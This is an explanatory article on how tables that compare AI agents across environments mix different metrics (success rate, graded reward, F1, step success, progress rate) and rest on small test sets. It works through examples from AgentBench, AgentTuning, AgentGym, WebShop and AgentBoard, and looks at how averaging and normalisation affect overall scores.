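# Comparing AI agents in one table when the metrics differ and the test sets are small

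## Agents, environments and the tables that compare them

An AI agent is a language model, together with its prompt and tools, that takes several actions to complete a task in an environment such as a Linux terminal, a database or a simulated web shop. Researchers usually report agents' results in a table with one row per agent and one column per environment. The numbers often measure different things, even though most run from 0 to 100, and some are based on only 20 test items, so it can be hard to tell from the table which agent is better.

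### From one run to one number

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains an early and influential table of this kind, which compares 27 language models in eight environments. One environment is a household that exists only as text, where a task is an instruction such as "Put a pan on the dining table". The agent reads the instruction and a description of the room, then writes a short thought and one action. It receives a reply that describes what the action changed, then writes its next thought and action. This continues for an estimated 35 turns per household task. One complete attempt at a task is called a run.

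A run may end because the agent finishes, uses up its allowed turns, writes output the environment cannot read, or picks an action that does not exist. Across all models, 64.1% of household runs ended with an invalid action, and 53.3% of database runs ended because the output broke the required format. A pass/fail rule counts these runs as failures, so a low score in the database column may reflect trouble with formatting instructions as much as trouble with databases.

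The tasks on which researchers test every agent in an environment form its test set, and *n* stands for their number. After each run a program assigns a score *r* between 0 and 1. The number in the table is usually the average of these scores, multiplied by 100:

column score = 100 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

In the household environment, *r* is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it does not, so the average is a success rate. The June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 78.0 there, completing 39 of 50 tasks. In the web shop, *r* can also fall between 0 and 1 as partial credit, so we cannot tell from GPT-4's score of 61.1 how many of the 200 purchases were entirely right.

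Terms vary from paper to paper. In a January 2026 guide to agent evaluations, the AI company Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a "trial", the same thing as a run. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses "task" to mean a whole environment.

"Agent" is the least settled of these terms. Zeng and colleagues define it broadly, as anything "capable of perceiving its environment, making decisions, and taking actions". In practice a language model needs a surrounding program, called a harness or scaffold, to pass its actions to the environment and return the replies. Liu and colleagues gave all their models the same simple prompting scheme, so their rows are labelled only with model names. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, instead define an agent as the model inside its harness. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares variants of one scaffold without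 training the model any further. A difference between two rows can come from the model, the program around it or both, and the row labels do not always make clear which.

### Why one table holds many environments

Authors put many environments side by side because they want to say something about agents in general. Liu and colleagues complain that most agent benchmarks of their time covered a single environment and so could not give a comprehensive picture of a model. A model with heavy training on computer code might do very well in a terminal and poorly everywhere else, and a benchmark made only of terminal tasks would flatter it. Their answer was to take three environments that call for code, three games and two websites:

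| Environment | What the agent does | Metric | Test tasks | Turns per task (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | answers questions and changes files in a Linux terminal | success rate | 144 | 8 |
| Database | queries and edits a database in SQL | success rate | 300 | 5 |
| Knowledge graph | answers questions from a large network of facts | F1 | 150 | 15 |
| Card game | plays a turn-based battle against a scripted opponent | reward | 20 | 30 |
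| Lateral thinking puzzles | works out a hidden story with yes-or-no questions | game progress | 50 | 25 |
| Household | carries out chores in a text simulation | success rate | 50 | 35 |
| Web shopping | finds and buys a product that fits a request | reward | 200 | 5 |
| Web browsing | clicks, types and selects on websites | step success rate | 177 | 10 |

The eight columns use five differently named metrics. The names are not entirely consistent, since the paper's running text gives a win rate for the card game and its overview lists a reward. Success in web browsing is measured for each step, such as one correct click, while success in the household is measured for the whole chore.

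The test counts add up to 1,091, and the largest is 15 times the smallest. They are small because an agent needs many calls to the language model for each task. The full test set takes around 13,000 calls, about as many as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that researchers commonly give to language models. The number of turns per task also helps explain why the counts are so uneven. The card game, the puzzles and the household tasks need the most turns and have the three smallest test sets, while the database tasks, at about five turns each, have the largest. The table therefore provides the least evidence on long tasks, which are arguably the closest to what people want agents for.

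Liu and colleagues also report an overall score for each model, which combines its eight other scores after rescaling them. GPT-4 scored 4.01 and the weakest model 0.03. These figures, like all those from AgentBench, AgentTuning and AgentGym, are for models from 2023 and 2024. They are useful for working through the arithmetic of such tables, but they do not show what agents can do now.

### How the format spread

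Two months after AgentBench, Zeng and colleagues reused most of it to train open models to act as agents. They wanted to show that the training gave the models "generalized agent abilities" and not just practice in particular environments. They collected successful runs, mostly by GPT-4, in six of the AgentBench environments and trained Meta's Llama 2 models on them, mixed with ordinary conversations. They then tested the resulting models, called AgentLM, on those six environments, which the paper calls held-in, and on six held-out environments that played no part in training.

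| Group | Environment | Metric | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-in | Household (ALFWorld) | success rate | 50 |
| Held-in | Web shopping (WebShop) | reward | 200 |
| Held-in | Web browsing (Mind2Web) | step success rate | 1,173 |
| Held-in | Knowledge graph | F1 | 150 |
| Held-in | Operating system | success rate | 144 |
| Held-in | Database | success rate | 300 |
| Held-out | Science experiments (SciWorld) | reward | 270 |
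| Held-out | Everyday computer tasks (MiniWoB++) | success rate | 460 |
| Held-out | Questions on Wikipedia (HotpotQA) | reward | 300 |
| Held-out | Realistic websites (WebArena) | success rate | 812 |
| Held-out | Reasoning without observations (ReWOO) | success rate | 350 |
| Held-out | Card game | success rate | 200 |

The split is better evidence of general ability than breadth alone, because a model cannot have memorised an environment left out of its training. The list also shows that columns with the same name in two papers can report different tests. Web browsing has 1,173 test items here and 177 in AgentBench. The card game has 200 games here and 20 in AgentBench, and its metric is a success rate here but a reward in AgentBench.

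Xi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *AgentGym*, went wider still. They built a platform on which agents can both train and take tests, with the aim of developing "generally-capable" agents, and assembled a test suite of 1,160 tasks in 14 environments. (The paper also counts 89 "tasks", by which it means types of task.) The conference version, which Xi, Ding and colleagues (2025) presented at the ACL meeting in Vienna, keeps the 14 environments and promises a "comprehensive benchmarking suite". The tasks in the 2024 version are spread very unevenly:

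| Test tasks in each environment | Environments |
|---|---|
| 200 | WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld, BIRD (database queries) |
| 100 | TextCraft (a crafting game) |
| 90 | BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) |
| 25 | a maze, Wordle |
| 20 | WebArena, and five tool-use environments: Weather, Movie, Academia, Sheet, TODOList |

Six of the 14 environments have 20 tasks each. Together they hold about a tenth of the tasks but would fill more than two fifths of the columns in a table with one column per environment. The main results cover 11 environments and leave out WebArena, Academia and Sheet, the three for which the suite has no training data. Later users test on their own subsets of the suite. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026), for example, drops several AgentGym environments because they need online services that the experimental set-up could not reach.

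The newest tables compare far stronger agents but are built the same way. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) test ten models on seven existing benchmarks of web search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and add a column of averages. Some of these benchmarks check an agent's code with automated tests, some compare its answer with a reference answer, and one relies on another model's judgment. They sampled tasks from each benchmark because running all of them would have cost too much. They kept 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, and 124 of the 1,266 in BrowseComp, which consists of hard web searches. The other five samples have between 50 and 80 tasks each.

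AgentTime goes furthest in mixing units. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mainly study whether agents can control how long they work, but they also report how well the agents did on the underlying work, which consists of 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, with between 2 and 28 tasks from each. They report sixteen of the benchmarks as percentages, which already combine pass/fail results, partial credit and ratings by a model acting as judge. They report another as a performance score from programming contests and the last in US dollars. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has 85.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions and, a few lines further down, $1.11 million as the final funds of a company that began with $200,000. Readers are unlikely to add those two figures together, but they may be more tempted to combine two percentages.

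### A score is an estimate

A list of 50 tasks matters mainly because it represents many other tasks like them. A column score therefore estimates, from a few tasks, how the agent would do on the larger collection they come from. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, where the larger collection is known, the score on 50 software bugs estimates the score on all 500. Those 500 in turn represent the bugs that programmers meet in their work.

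Small test sets make the estimate coarse. With 20 tasks, each task is worth five points, so every score in AgentGym's Weather, Movie and TODOList columns is a multiple of five. In the Movie column, GPT-4-Turbo scores 95 and Claude 3 Sonnet scores 80, a difference of 19 completed tasks against 16. Another 20 questions about films might have widened the gap or closed it. Scores also vary by chance between runs, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Anthropic recommends several attempts per task for this reason, and Li and colleagues ran everything three times. Liu and colleagues did not repeat trials, and chose the model's most probable output at every step to make their results reproducible.

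An estimate can also be biased if the test tasks are not typical. Xi and colleagues put 200 of their 6,910 shopping instructions in the test set, but they describe their selection as "diverse and challenging" rather than random. If the chosen tasks are harder than the rest, the score understates how well an agent would do on the whole collection, and a larger test set chosen in the same way would not remove the bias.

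Inferring general ability from the columns is an even larger step. No list exists of all the settings in which an agent might work, so Liu and colleagues could not draw their eight environments from one at random. They took some from earlier research and built others. Good results in eight hand-picked settings are some evidence about a ninth, and AgentTuning's held-out half is a sensible attempt to gather such evidence directly. But the sampling calculations that apply to tasks within a column help little here.

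The central claim of AgentTuning, by Zeng and colleagues, is that their largest model, AgentLM-70B, performs comparably to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on environments left out of AgentLM-70B's training. In the table's six held-out columns, GPT-3.5 leads in five, by between 0.4 and 6 points, and AgentLM-70B leads in one, the Wikipedia questions, by 4.2 points. Whether "comparable" is a fair summary depends on two questions that arise for every table of this kind.

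One question is whether columns that measure different things can be combined at all, so that a lead in answering questions makes up for a deficit in operating websites. Researchers disagree in practice. Zeng and colleagues rescale the scores and average them, while *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), a benchmark with 16 environments, treats its reward scales as "not comparable across tasks" and builds its leaderboard on ranks. The other question is how far each column can be trusted, given the number of tasks and runs behind it, and whether a lead of 0.4 points, or even of 6, would hold up in a second test on new tasks.

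## What success rate, reward and F1 each measure

A point of success rate is one finished task in every hundred, but a point of reward, F1 or game progress may come from many tasks that the agent didn't finish. Whether a lead in one column can make up for a deficit in another therefore depends on what a point measures in each.

### Success rate and graded reward

A success rate is the percentage of tasks an agent passes, so it needs a rule that sorts every run into pass or fail. The rule can differ even between papers that use the same environment. In the Weather and Movie environments, *AgentGym* (Xi and colleagues) passes any run whose final answer matches the reference answer. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced these environments, accepts an answer only if the agent reached it through the databases, and it uses questions chosen because models of the time could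 not answer them from memory. A newer model that remembers the answer would pass under AgentGym's rule but should fail under AgentBoard's.

A graded reward gives partial credit, and WebShop, the simulated shop in both AgentBench and AgentGym, has a well-documented one. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, asked crowd workers to write shopping requests and scored each purchase by the requirements it met:

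*r* = type match × (attributes met + options met + price met) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

"Price met" is 1 if the product is within the price limit and 0 otherwise. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have soft soles and cost less than $90. It contains two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and the price, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys the right shoe in red scores 0.75, provided the type match is 1. Buying the shoe in the right colour for $95 would also score 0.75, because every requirement has the same weight.

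The type match lowers the reward when the agent buys the wrong kind of product. Butter and plant-based meat can both be cruelty-free and come in packs of two, so without this factor, buying one could earn the reward meant for the other. *ExpeL* (2023) describes the type match as measuring how much the nouns and pronouns in two product titles overlap.

Yao and colleagues calculate a task score and a success rate from the same rewards. The task score is the average reward times 100, and the success rate is the share of requests on which the agent earned the full reward of 1. An agent can earn the full reward with a different product from the one the crowd worker had in mind, since many shirts satisfy a request for a red shirt.

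Other graded rewards follow different rules. ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science, awards up to 100 points for subgoals, which are weighted very unevenly. Ma and colleagues give the example of freezing orange juice. An agent can earn all 100 points by completing three subgoals in sequence (focusing on the juice, having it in liquid form, and having it in solid form). Finding the juice and putting it in the freezer are "optional" subgoals that may be worth only one point each, so an agent can do much of the work and still score close to 0.

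BabyAI is a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball". Xi and colleagues describe its reward as 0 unless the agent reaches the goal, and lower the more steps the agent takes. They don't say how much each step lowers it. If the reward for reaching the goal were 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), for example, an agent that took 5 of 20 allowed steps would earn 0.775, and one that took 15 would earn 0.325. Ma and colleagues, who converted the grid world into text, instead describe the original reward as a point each time the agent finds or picks up a new object.

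### Three meanings of "reward"

The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, where it often means a signal after each step. In AgentGym's maze, for example, the agent loses one point for every move until it reaches the goal, so a longer route gives a lower total. WebShop instead gives partial credit once, after the purchase that ends the run, as *Grounded Language Agent for Product Search via Intelligent Web Interactions* (2024) explains. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the reward is 1 if the agent makes the requested item and 0 otherwise, so the average reward equals the success rate.

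"Dense reward" is just as ambiguous. Xi and colleagues use the term for rewards that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while Ma and colleagues use it for scores that rise often during a run. WebShop's reward is dense only in the first sense. Wordle has the same penalty per step as the maze, but Xi and colleagues report success rates for both, so their table has no negative numbers.

### F1, steps and plot points

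A question in AgentBench's knowledge-graph environment can have several correct answers, and the agent may find some of them and add a few wrong ones. Precision is the share of the agent's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct answers that the agent gave. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*c* / (*a* + *g*)

Here *a* is the number of answers the agent gave, *g* is the number of correct answers that exist, and *c* is the number of the agent's answers that are correct. If four correct answers exist and the agent gives three, two of them right, precision is 2/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. If only one correct answer exists and the agent gives one answer, F1 is either 0 or 1, like a pass/fail result.

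Researchers can compute a column's F1 score by averaging the F1 of each question or by pooling the answers to all questions, and the two results can differ a lot. Suppose a test set has two questions. One has a single correct answer, which the agent finds, for an F1 of 1. The other has ten correct answers, and the agent gives ten, of which two are right, for an F1 of 0.2. The average is 0.6. When the answers are pooled, the agent has given 11 answers and found three of the 11 correct ones, so F1 is 3/11, or about 0.27.

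The average of per-question scores weights every question equally. The pooled version weights each question by *a* + *g*, so questions with long lists of answers dominate, and an agent can change the weights by giving more answers. The usual methods for estimating the uncertainty of an average apply directly only to the per-question version. Liu and colleagues call their metric "the answer F1", which usually means the per-question average but could mean either.

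AgentBench scores its web-browsing tasks by step success rate, which counts correct steps rather than finished tasks. These tasks take about ten turns each. If an agent had a 60% chance of getting each of ten steps right, independently of the others, it would get all ten right in about 0.6% of tasks (0.6¹⁰). Real mistakes probably cluster in the harder tasks, which would leave more tasks free of errors, but an agent could still score 60 in this column and finish very few tasks.

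For the lateral thinking puzzles, Liu and colleagues split each hidden story into plot points and measure game progress, the share of those points that the agent has guessed by the end of the game. An agent that guesses three of five has a game progress of 0.6.

### What a score of 60 can mean

These definitions rule out the idea that 60 means the same in every column. Apart from the success rate, each metric allows very different sets of results with the same average:

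| Metric | One way to score 60 | Another way to score 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | the agent completes 60% of the tasks | none |
| WebShop reward | every purchase meets three of five requirements | 60% of purchases are perfect and the rest earn nothing |
| Answer F1 | every list of answers is partly right | 60% of the lists are perfect and the rest contain nothing right |
| Step success rate | six of ten steps are right in every task | all steps are right in 60% of equally long tasks and none in the rest |
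| Game progress | the agent guesses three of five plot points in every puzzle | the agent solves 60% of the puzzles and guesses nothing in the rest |
| BabyAI reward | the agent reaches every goal, but slowly | the agent reaches about two thirds of the goals, and quickly |

For WebShop the relation between the two numbers is exact. If *s* is the share of tasks with full reward and *m* is the average reward on all the other tasks, then

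average reward = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

Since *m* cannot be negative, the success rate in WebShop cannot be higher than the task score. In BabyAI, as Xi and colleagues describe it, the success rate cannot be lower than the score, because a failed run earns 0 and a successful one earns at most 1. So an agent with a score of 60 completed at most 60% of the tasks in WebShop, or at least 60% in BabyAI.

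Researchers sometimes overlook such differences in their own results. Xi and colleagues write that GPT-4-Turbo "performs only 15.50% and 14.38%" on WebShop and ScienceWorld. The WebShop figure is a success rate, or 31 of 200 purchases, but the ScienceWorld figure is an average reward, which doesn't show how many experiments the model completed.

### When reward and success rate disagree

Yao and colleagues report both numbers for the same agents, so their results show whether the choice of metric can change a ranking. They trained one agent to imitate human shoppers, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, and tested both versions on 500 requests, with three trials. The last column below is calculated with the formula above.

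| Agent | Task score | Success rate | Average reward on tasks without full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: buy the first search result | 45.6 | 9.6% | 0.40 |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1% | 0.43 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 0.47 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% | 0.56 |

The ranking of the two trained agents depends on the metric, because reinforcement learning raised the task score by 2.5 points but lowered the success rate by 0.4 percentage points. The paper's introduction reports the reinforcement-learning agent's results as those of "our best agent", but the results section gives the success rate of "our best model" as 29.1%, which is the imitation agent's figure.

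The extra training improved the failed purchases but barely changed the number of perfect ones. Yao and colleagues found that the agent had become "greedy", as its runs were about half as long and it looked at fewer products. It matched more attributes and kept to the price more often, but its score for choosing the right options, such as size or colour, fell from 45.2 to 38.9. A single wrong option takes away only part of the reward, but it is enough to make the purchase count as a failure.

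The 0.4-point drop in success rate is weak evidence that the agent got worse at finishing tasks, since it amounts to only two requests in 500. When Yao and colleagues tried 100 requests on the real Amazon site, reinforcement learning again raised the score, from 61.5 to 65.9, and lowered the success rate, from 27% to 25%. On eBay, the score rose and the success rate stayed at 21%.

AgentBoard contains a much larger reversal. Ma and colleagues tested 19 models released between 2022 and 2024 on 251 shopping tasks and reported a graded score next to each success rate. Lemur-70b leads CodeLlama-13b by 71.8 to 65.5 on the graded score, but it made 29 correct purchases to CodeLlama-13b's 65. The graded score differs slightly from WebShop's reward. It averages the best available match on the search, product and order pages, so an agent gets some credit for finding the right product even if it buys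 another.

AgentBench and AgentGym report different metrics for the same web shopping environment. AgentBench reports reward, and GPT-4 scores 61.1. AgentGym reports success rate, and GPT-4-Turbo scores 15.5. These figures don't establish that the newer model is far worse at shopping, because the metrics, prompts and requests differ as well as the models. We cannot say how much of the gap comes from the metric, but it could be most of it. In AgentBoard, the same GPT-4 runs have a graded score of 76.5 and a success rate of 39.0%.

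A results column may contain a different metric from the one whose formula appears in the paper's appendix. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) gives WebShop's graded formula but counts a purchase as a success only if it matches the request exactly.

### Floors, ceilings and credit for doing nothing

An agent that buys nothing in WebShop earns no reward, but the simple rule in the table above scores 45.6. It pastes the whole request into the search box and buys the first result without choosing any options. It scores this high because a product that resembles the request usually has some of the right attributes and often an acceptable price. A task score of 50 is therefore barely better than the rule's, while a success rate of 50% would have been far above that of any agent Yao and colleagues trained. The reinforcement-learning agent closes 46% of the gap between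 the rule and the human experts on task score, and 38% on success rate.

High floors also bring agents' scores closer together. On AgentBoard's shopping tasks, the 19 models' graded scores range from 53.6 to 76.5, so the highest is less than one and a half times the lowest. Their success rates range from 10.8% to 39.0%, so the highest is more than three times the lowest.

Some scoring rules can give credit before the agent has acted. In AgentBoard's block-stacking game, a goal might require block A to be on block B and block B to be on the table. If both blocks start on the table, half the goal is already met. Ma and colleagues set progress to 0 at the start, but their formula takes the best match over all states, including the initial one. The weakest model scores only 4.1 on the planning games, so such credit was probably rare there.

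Credit for work the agent did not do may have been more common in AgentBoard's tool-operation tasks, which include spreadsheets scored by the share of cells that match a finished sheet. Six models completed none of the 40 tool-operation tasks and still scored between 26.9 and 38.6. Some of that may be credit for cells that were correct from the start, but the published averages do not separate this from progress the models made. Similarly, Claude 3 Haiku and two Llama 2 models all score exactly 0.83 in AgentGym's ScienceWorld column, which looks more like a few points that almost any agent collects than equal skill.

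The highest achievable score also varies. In BabyAI, a discount for every step would keep even a perfect player below 100. For WebShop, Yao and colleagues built an oracle that could see the hidden scoring and try every product and option in the search results. Using the request itself as the search query, it scored 94.9 and fully satisfied 85.4% of requests. Better queries raised both figures slightly, so neither is a strict maximum. Human experts succeeded on only 59.6% of requests, which Yao and colleagues attribute partly to some crowd workers lacking the patience and consistency the task demands.

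### The case for partial credit

Ma and colleagues argue that a success rate treats an agent that almost finished and an agent that hardly started as equal failures. Their alternative, the progress rate, divides a task into *K* subgoals and records the largest share of them that the agent has met at any one point so far:

progress rate at step *t* = highest value up to step *t* of (subgoals met / *K*)

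To put a clean egg in the microwave, the agent has to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge brings progress to 0.25. The formula keeps the highest value reached, so the score doesn't drop if the agent later undoes its own work. For tasks with a measurable end state, such as the block-stacking game, Ma and colleagues measure how closely the current state matches the goal instead of counting subgoals.

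The progress rate is most informative when tasks are hard. In AgentBoard's text adventures, 13 of the 19 models completed none of the 20 games, so their success rates are all zero, but their progress rates range from 0 to 20.4. In science experiments, Mistral-7b completed two of 90 tasks and Llama2-13b completed none, but their progress rates are 15.8 and 1.1. Success rates would therefore be of little use for checking whether a change to a weak model has helped.

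To check the metric against human judgment, four of the paper's authors rated the progress of 60 runs for each of eight kinds of task, without seeing the automatic scores. The correlation between their ratings and the automatic scores was above 0.95 for every kind of task. This is good evidence that the scoring program works as its designers intended, but because the raters had also designed the metric, it is weaker evidence that each step earns the right amount of credit, such as a quarter of the total for opening the fridge when the task is to put a clean egg in the microwave.

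Using subgoals can also mean changing the tasks. Ma and colleagues wanted each task to have a single set of necessary subgoals, so they rewrote 36 of the 90 ScienceWorld tasks and 4 of the 112 BabyAI tasks. For example, an instruction to freeze orange juice became one to freeze it in the kitchen, with a list of equipment. They say such changes left the difficulty the same, but the new wording specifies where to go and what to use.

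The more recent *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea but changes the scoring. It writes each subgoal as a short note, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and asks a language model to judge whether the agent met it. It also measures speed with "progress per turn", which divides the final progress by the number of turns needed to reach it, so an agent that reaches 0.8 in four turns scores 0.2. Another metric, the area under the progress curve, gives higher scores to agents that make progress early. Both are useful for comparing agents within one environment, but a reader could also mistake these scores for a share of completed tasks.

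### The case for pass or fail

For many users, partial credit has little value. A shopper who asked for black-and-blue sneakers and received red ones will probably send them back, even though the purchase earned 0.75. On AgentBoard's database questions, CodeLlama-34b makes more progress than CodeLlama-13b (60.0 against 52.5) but succeeds less often (13.3% against 25.0%), because it often fails to issue the "finish" action. Ma and colleagues count this in favour of the progress rate, which depends less on such quirks, but someone waiting for the answer might reasonably see the missing last step as the most important fact about the agent.

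Partial credit also depends on weights that the benchmark's designers choose. WebShop gives a missed price limit the same weight as a missing attribute, and ScienceWorld may give a necessary step only one point in 100. Yao and colleagues later listed a redesign of WebShop's attribute and option scores among their changes for a second version, to make the reward "more faithful to human evaluation".

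A success rate avoids these weights and is a share of tasks in every column, but it still depends on the pass mark. Chong and colleagues make this explicit by defining success as progress at or above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1, a run that met nine of ten subgoals counts as a failure, just like a run that met none.

Xi and colleagues made this conversion when they trained their own agents. Their results table keeps graded rewards for ScienceWorld and BabyAI, but during training they set every reward below 1 to 0, "for simplicity and consistency", so the agent learned only from runs that earned 1. A purchase with one wrong option taught it no more than a run with no purchase. Where full success is rare, this can leave few examples to learn from. On ScienceWorld, their self-trained agent scored 38.00, while an agent that only imitated a larger set of demonstrations scored 74.47.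 Discarding partial successes may have contributed to the gap, but the imitating agent also had about twice as many science demonstrations, which is at least as good an explanation.

The threshold for success can differ even within one paper. In a separate experiment with a different training method, the same researchers counted a run as good if its reward was above 0.9, instead of requiring a reward of 1.

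The conversion is hard to reconcile with BabyAI's rewards. If every step lowers the reward, even a successful run earns less than 1, and the training rule should have excluded it. Yet Xi and colleagues print a reward of 1.0 for a successful BabyAI run of three actions. The discount may not apply to such short runs, or the program may use a separate signal for success. The published description does not fully explain how the numbers in the BabyAI column were calculated.

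### An unclear unit in the BabyAI column

The same column contains a larger puzzle. The three AgentLM models, which come from AgentTuning, score between 0.45 and 0.66 on BabyAI, while the agents that Xi and colleagues trained score between 69 and 83. Readers cannot tell from the table whether the small numbers are percentages, which would mean almost total failure, or fractions of 1, which would mean 45 to 66 on the scale of the other rows. The 2025 conference version prints the same figures. It also adds results on "out-of-domain" BabyAI tasks, which the trained agents had not seen in training:

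| Agent | BabyAI score | Average rounds used, out of 20 | Out-of-domain BabyAI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat-7B | 0.23 | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| AgentLM-7B | 0.49 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| AgentLM-70B | 0.66 | 6.3 | not reported |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.93 | 19.9 | not reported |
| Trained on the smaller set of demonstrations | 69.31 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Trained on the larger set of demonstrations | 74.19 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
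| Self-trained | 82.70 | 4.3 | 6.2 |

The out-of-domain results are the best evidence that the scores are fractions. If 0.23 and 0.49 mean 23% and 49%, all five agents with both scores score 10 to 13 times lower on the out-of-domain tasks. If they are already percentages, Llama2-Chat-7B and AgentLM-7B score about ten times higher on those tasks, while the other three score more than ten times lower. Training on the ordinary tasks could produce some difference between the agents, but such a neat reversal would be surprising.

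The number of rounds supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Claude 3 Haiku almost always reached the limit of 20 rounds, as one would expect from an agent that rarely reaches its goal. AgentLM-70B stopped after 6.3 rounds on average, about as early as the successful agents. But runs can also end early in failure. On Wordle, AgentLM-7B used 2.0 of its 8 rounds on average and solved only 4% of the puzzles.

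As a partial independent check, AgentBoard reports that AgentLM-70B completed 27.7% of the BabyAI tasks and had a progress rate of 38.0, so the model could complete some tasks in this grid world. However, AgentBoard included a worked example in the prompt, whereas Xi and colleagues gave no examples to models that had trained on expert runs. That difference could have caused a real collapse in performance.

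Other details suggest that the BabyAI figures are percentages. The AgentLM rows use percentages in every other column, including ScienceWorld, where the reward is also graded. Claude 3 Haiku's 1.93 cannot be a fraction of 1, so at least one model scored close to zero on BabyAI. The figures were also unchanged in the conference version a year later.

Fractions seem more likely, but the published evidence does not prove an error, and only the results for individual tasks could settle the question. AgentLM-70B's 0.66 would put it well ahead of DeepSeek-Chat, which scores 45.67, if it is a fraction, but behind Claude 3 Haiku if it is a percentage.

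## Averaging different metrics into one overall score

The simplest overall score is the plain mean of an agent's column scores. GPT-4's eight scores in *AgentBench* add up to 392.4, so its mean is 49.1. Using the mean assumes that a point in one column is worth the same as a point in any other. Two points from finishing one more household chore therefore count as much as two points in web shopping, even if the shopping points come entirely from purchases that still miss a requirement.

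### Equal weight for environments or for tasks

The plain mean also gives every environment the same weight, however many tasks it contains. The alternative is to give every task the same weight. If *s*ₖ is the agent's score in environment *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of tasks there and *K* is the number of environments, then

mean per environment = (*s*₁ + … + *s*_K) / *K*

mean per task = (*n*₁*s*₁ + … + *n*_K*s*_K) / (*n*₁ + … + *n*_K)

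When every column is a success rate, the mean per task is the share of all tasks in the table that the agent completed.

The choice between averaging per task and per domain matters little when test sets are of similar size. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) test ways of shortening an agent's history on 260 tasks: 80 in coding, 50 in office work, 60 in security and 70 on the web. Their unmodified agent scores 77.0, 81.8, 47.8 and 72.1 in the four domains, for an average of 69.9 per task (the figure they report) and 69.7 per domain. Their best method improves both averages by 1.7 points. To save resources, they make some comparisons on 40 tasks, ten from each domain, which makes the two averages equal.

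AgentBench's largest test set is 15 times its smallest, so the choice between a plain mean and a mean per task matters more. Anthropic's Claude 2 leads the older Claude 1.3 by 33.3 to 32.3 on the plain mean, but both score 30.7 on the mean per task. The conference version of the paper, by Liu and colleagues, lists 100 web-browsing tasks instead of 177 and reports the same scores. With those counts, the mean per task is 33.0 for Claude 2 and 31.2 for Claude 1.3. Claude 2 scored 0 in web browsing, so it benefits when that test set shrinks. A mean per task can therefore depend on how many tasks the designers had the resources to include.

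The same choice arises in *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026), a paper on testing optimisation software, which gives each group of test problems equal weight. It notes that equal weight per problem or per run may suit other purposes, and recommends that authors state their rule before anyone interprets a ranking. For agents, the mean per environment estimates the score in an environment drawn at random from the table. The mean per task estimates the score on a task drawn at random from all the test sets together, but few users have a workload that matches either.

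### AgentBench's overall score

Liu and colleagues use neither of these means. They divide each score by the average score of all their models in that environment, then take the mean of the eight results:

overall score = (*s*₁/*m*₁ + *s*₂/*m*₂ + … + *s*₈/*m*₈) / 8

The models whose scores determine the averages *m* form the reference pool, which here consists of the 27 models from 2023 in the original paper. An agent that matches the pool's average in every environment has an overall score of 1. For GPT-4, taking the columns from the operating system to web browsing, the calculation is

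(42.4/10.8 + 32.0/13.0 + 58.8/13.9 + 74.5/12.0 + 16.6/3.5 + 78.0/13.0 + 61.1/30.7 + 29.0/11.6) / 8 = 32.06 / 8 = 4.01

which agrees with the published score.

Division has the benefit of cancelling each column's unit, so it does not matter whether a column runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, as long as every row uses the same unit. Zeng and colleagues use this in *AgentTuning* to combine three percentages with MT-Bench, a conversation test on which their models score between 6 and 9. Division could not fix the BabyAI column in *AgentGym*, where some rows may be fractions and others percentages.

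The result is still a weighted mean of the original scores, with each column weighted by 1/*m*, so a point counts more in columns where the pool's average is lower. One point in the lateral thinking puzzles (divisor 3.5) counts about nine times as much as one point in web shopping (divisor 30.7). An agent that scored 100 in every column would have an overall score of about 10.1, and more than a third of it would come from the puzzles.

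### Does dividing by the average make the score fairer?

Liu and colleagues argue that environments with generally high scores, such as web shopping, heavily affect a plain mean and overshadow the others, which they consider unsuitable for a benchmark of general ability. They say their rule of dividing by the average "ensures fairness and consistency".

The first step is wrong because a column's average doesn't determine its influence on the ranking. If every agent's score in one column rose by 30 points, every plain mean would rise by 3.75 and the gaps between agents would stay the same. The ranking depends on differences between agents, so a column's spread matters more than its average. The table below measures spread by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a model's score from the column average. It is calculated from the published scores of all 27 models.

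| Column | Pool average | Share of total weight | Spread of scores | Spread after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 10.8 | 11% | 9.3 | 0.86 |
| Database | 13.0 | 10% | 8.9 | 0.69 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 9% | 16.1 | 1.16 |
| Card game | 12.0 | 10% | 18.8 | 1.56 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 3.5 | 35% | 4.6 | 1.32 |
| Household | 13.0 | 10% | 19.6 | 1.50 |
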